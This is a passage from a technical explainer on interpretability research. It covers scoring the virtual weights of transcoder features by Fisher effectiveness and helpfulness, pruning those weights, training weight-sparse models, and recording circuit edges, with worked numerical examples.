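| Tokens and positions to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
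| Tokens and positions to logits, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the 2.9 million parameters of the original model. With a correction for the transcoder's error, the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original.

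To find out which of these weights matter, Turner and colleagues use two measures. Fisher effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. Let p be those probabilities and c the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit. Then

effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(c)]

Var_p(c) is the variance of the amounts in c, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The result approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight, in nats, the unit of the model's loss. Turner and colleagues averaged it over about 537 million tokens.

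For a weight w from a source with activation a to the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[a² × pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)]

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target token is never plausible. Suppose w is 2 and the source has an activation of 1 on one token in a hundred. The effectiveness is 0.0018 if pⱼ is 0.1 on those tokens, but 0.000002, about 900 times smaller, if pⱼ is 0.0001. For weights into a feature, Turner and colleagues convert the counterfactual score described earlier into its effect on the output probabilities.

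Effectiveness has no sign, so it does not show whether the change makes the prediction better or worse. Helpfulness does. It is the average rise in the model's loss when the researcher removes the weight. For a weight into the logit of token j,

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ × (1 − e^(−aw))) + aw × 1(j is the next token)]

The last factor is 1 when token j actually comes next and 0 otherwise.

A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token, bringing its probability to 0.2. If that token comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.81. If another token comes next, removing it lowers the loss by 0.19. The weight therefore helps on average only if its token comes next in more than about 9.5 percent of such cases. Turner and colleagues found that even weights with clearly positive average helpfulness made the loss worse on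 many batches of text, so it takes a lot of data to determine whether a weight helps or hurts on average.

### From "IN" to "utions"

A large virtual weight can be misleading. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths reduce the probability of "utions" to almost zero.

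Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list. The top tokens are then "T", "E" and other plausible continuations in capital letters, in that order. This example does not depend on the quality of a transcoder, since the path runs directly from a token to a logit.

The three main paths through the model also show how little one connection can explain. The direct path most strongly favours " Mrs", the attention path favours "ely", and the MLP path favours "ATION". None ranks "E" first, but all three support it to some extent, and together they make it the prediction.

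Some large virtual weights are helpful. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to the pieces of Chinese characters that it should predict. But a feature for the ends of European words, especially French ones, has its largest weights to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but several of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

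To see the pattern across the whole model, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights neither helped nor hurt. In the middle of the range, some weights helped and others hurt. At the top, all were helpful, and within each kind of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a connection is useful, but moderate effectiveness is not.

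### How many weights the model needs

If interference weights are irrelevant or harmful, removing them should not raise the loss much. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used to compute the scores.

| Share of weights removed | Weights remaining | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
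| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing all tokens with equal probability. On this scale, removing 85 percent of the weights loses about 1.4 percent of what the model has learned. Removing weights by size alone works much worse. Even when weights are chosen by effectiveness, performance is poor if only 1 percent of them remain, which is about the number of parameters in the original model.

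Removing weights can eliminate a rare mechanism even if average loss rises only slightly. To remove 70 percent of the weights, the cutoff is an effectiveness of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A weight that changes the output by 0.01 nats on one token in a hundred million has an average effect of 10⁻¹⁰, so it would be removed. Effectiveness, like a mean of contribution scores, can be equally low for a rare effect and a weak one.

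Turner and colleagues also estimated the limits of any method for removing weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had a positive mean helpfulness and 12.7 percent were dead. Tens of percent are still helpful when counting only weights whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. Harmful weights were nearly as common as helpful ones, but the helpful weights had a combined effect about 13 times as large.

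Far fewer weights are needed if a researcher accepts losing some helpful ones. About 2.4 percent of all weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent account for 99 percent. Even 2.4 percent is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the parameter count of the original model. These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, and removing millions together may have a different effect.

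### Why the basis matters more than the score

Unlike expected attribution, Fisher effectiveness accounts for whether a contribution reaches the output. But Turner and colleagues consider the two measures similar and say that refining the effectiveness score further would achieve little. Pruning by effectiveness already removes nearly as many weights as their helpfulness estimates suggest is possible. They also think expected attribution will remain useful as a substitute that takes less compute, because neither of their measures scales well to the largest models.

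They see more promise in a better basis, meaning a better choice of units. Suppose that each of 100 French word stems makes 100 French endings more likely. Describing this token by token takes 10,000 weights. Adding a single feature for French between the stems and endings reduces this to 200 weights, 100 into the feature and 100 out of it. That description is 50 times shorter, but scoring the original weights would not lead to it, because every one of them may be helpful and so no score could justify removing them.

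It is still unclear which basis is best. Turner and colleagues mention languages and parts of speech as possible units, and suspect that some features of their own transcoder combine several meanings. Arora and colleagues find that individual MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The number of important edge weights in a model therefore depends partly on the chosen units, and a connection may need far fewer qualifications in some bases than in others.

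### Training for sparse connections

Researchers can train for few connections from the start instead of removing weights afterwards. The penalty in Jacobian SAEs does this for a single MLP, but it leaves many small gradients instead of exact zeros. Farnik and colleagues found that the penalty produced much sparser connections in trained models than in models with random parameters, which suggests that it picks up structure the model has learned.

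Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders learn a mask along with their features, and the mask sets most virtual weights to exactly zero. It can keep negative weights. Because the mask is the same for all inputs, two features are either always connected or never connected. In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, many features and connections looked interpretable with about 100 connections per working feature, but a large share of the features never fired and the reconstruction was poor. The transcoders also took their attention patterns from the original model, so the connections do not explain where the model attends.

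A more radical approach is to make the language model itself sparse. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Pruning these models to perform simple tasks gave circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which shows that the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

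OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that, for a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable, although larger models improve this tradeoff. The researchers think it unlikely that anyone will train the most capable models this way, because sparse models are "extremely expensive to train and deploy".

A small circuit may also misdescribe the model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that pruning can find circuits that were not really present in the original model. Drori warns against judging methods only by circuit size and task performance.

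Pursuing these two goals can produce a misleading circuit. Suppose one edge adds 5 to the logit of the right answer and another adds 3 to the logit of the wrong one, so the full model favours the right answer by 2. Pruning the second edge makes the circuit smaller and raises the margin to 5. The circuit then scores better on both measures, even though it omits the model's support for the wrong answer.

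Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests individual weights in several models and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones in sparse models are interpretable, far more than in dense models. But it notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. So even when a weight is fixed and interpretable, explaining it may require describing the contexts in which it acts.

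### Combining weights with examples

*Circuit Insights* uses virtual weights where they are reliable and examples elsewhere. Its first method, WeightLens, is meant to describe a transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it. For each feature, it selects the earlier features whose virtual weights are statistical outliers. Its candidates are the tokens already associated with those features and the tokens whose embeddings match the feature directly. It then runs each candidate through the model by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

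This produced a description for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. The descriptions predicted what would activate a feature about as well as descriptions based on its strongest examples, or better. But they covered less of what activates it, probably because many features also depend on context.

One feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "all". The tokens with the largest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. It also has a large weight from an earlier feature for "all", which contributes strongly to it on a real prompt. Here the check on single tokens discards the accidental connections and keeps the useful one.

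The other feature responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. It has a large weight from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", which seems sensible, but those words do not activate it when they appear alone. They may matter only within code, or the weight may be accidental. The weight and the check are not enough to distinguish these explanations, so a researcher has to look at the scores on real inputs.

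The second method, CircuitLens, does this by collecting about 100 inputs that activate a feature at different strengths. For each input, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contribute substantially, then groups inputs whose lists overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first layer averaged 1.05 groups, while features in layer 7 averaged 4.5, so an average edge weight into a layer 7 feature may combine several sets of causes.

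However, the number of groups can depend on the clustering settings, so it is not a count of mechanisms. For a feature that responds to colour words, a small change in one setting split a group into two. The method also drops contributors that appear on too few inputs, which reduces noise but can hide rare causes.

### The smallest useful record

No single number describes both what a connection does and how much the model uses it, so a published edge needs several. Four are enough in most cases: the virtual weight, the share of inputs on which both features are active, the conditional mean, and the standard deviation of the scores averaged in that mean. The table gives these numbers for the ten-input example, assuming that A, C and D act on the direct path with activations of 4, 5 and 4 whenever they fire.

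| Source | Virtual weight | Both features active | Conditional mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 30% | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| B | none | 20% | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 4.33 |
| D | −1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A reader can calculate other summaries from the record and the share of inputs on which the target is active, here 40 percent. A's average score when both features are active is 1.5 × 0.4/0.3 = 2, and the same calculation gives 10 for C. A's standard deviation of 0.87 matches a contribution of exactly 2 on three of the target's four active inputs and 0 on the fourth. A higher figure would show that the size of A's contribution also varied when both features were active. Only the virtual weight is independent of the dataset, so the record must also list the texts used to calculate the other three numbers.

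B has no virtual weight because it acts through an MLP. The record should instead give the mean and standard deviation of its gradient over all inputs where B is active. If B's activation is always 1 when it fires, as assumed earlier, the gradient has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Readers can tell from this wide spread that one slope cannot describe the connection.

For D, all the numbers except the virtual weight are zero, just as they would be for an accidental connection. But the mean counterfactual score of −0.2 from the earlier comparison shows that D does suppress the target, so edges with strongly negative virtual weights need this score as a fifth number.

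Storing a record for every pair is impossible with ten million features, but few pairs are active at once. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 features are active at each token, or roughly 4,000 pairs. A program can therefore build the records from the pairs it encounters. It would never encounter D and its target active together, so finding inhibitors like D requires a separate search using counterfactual scores.
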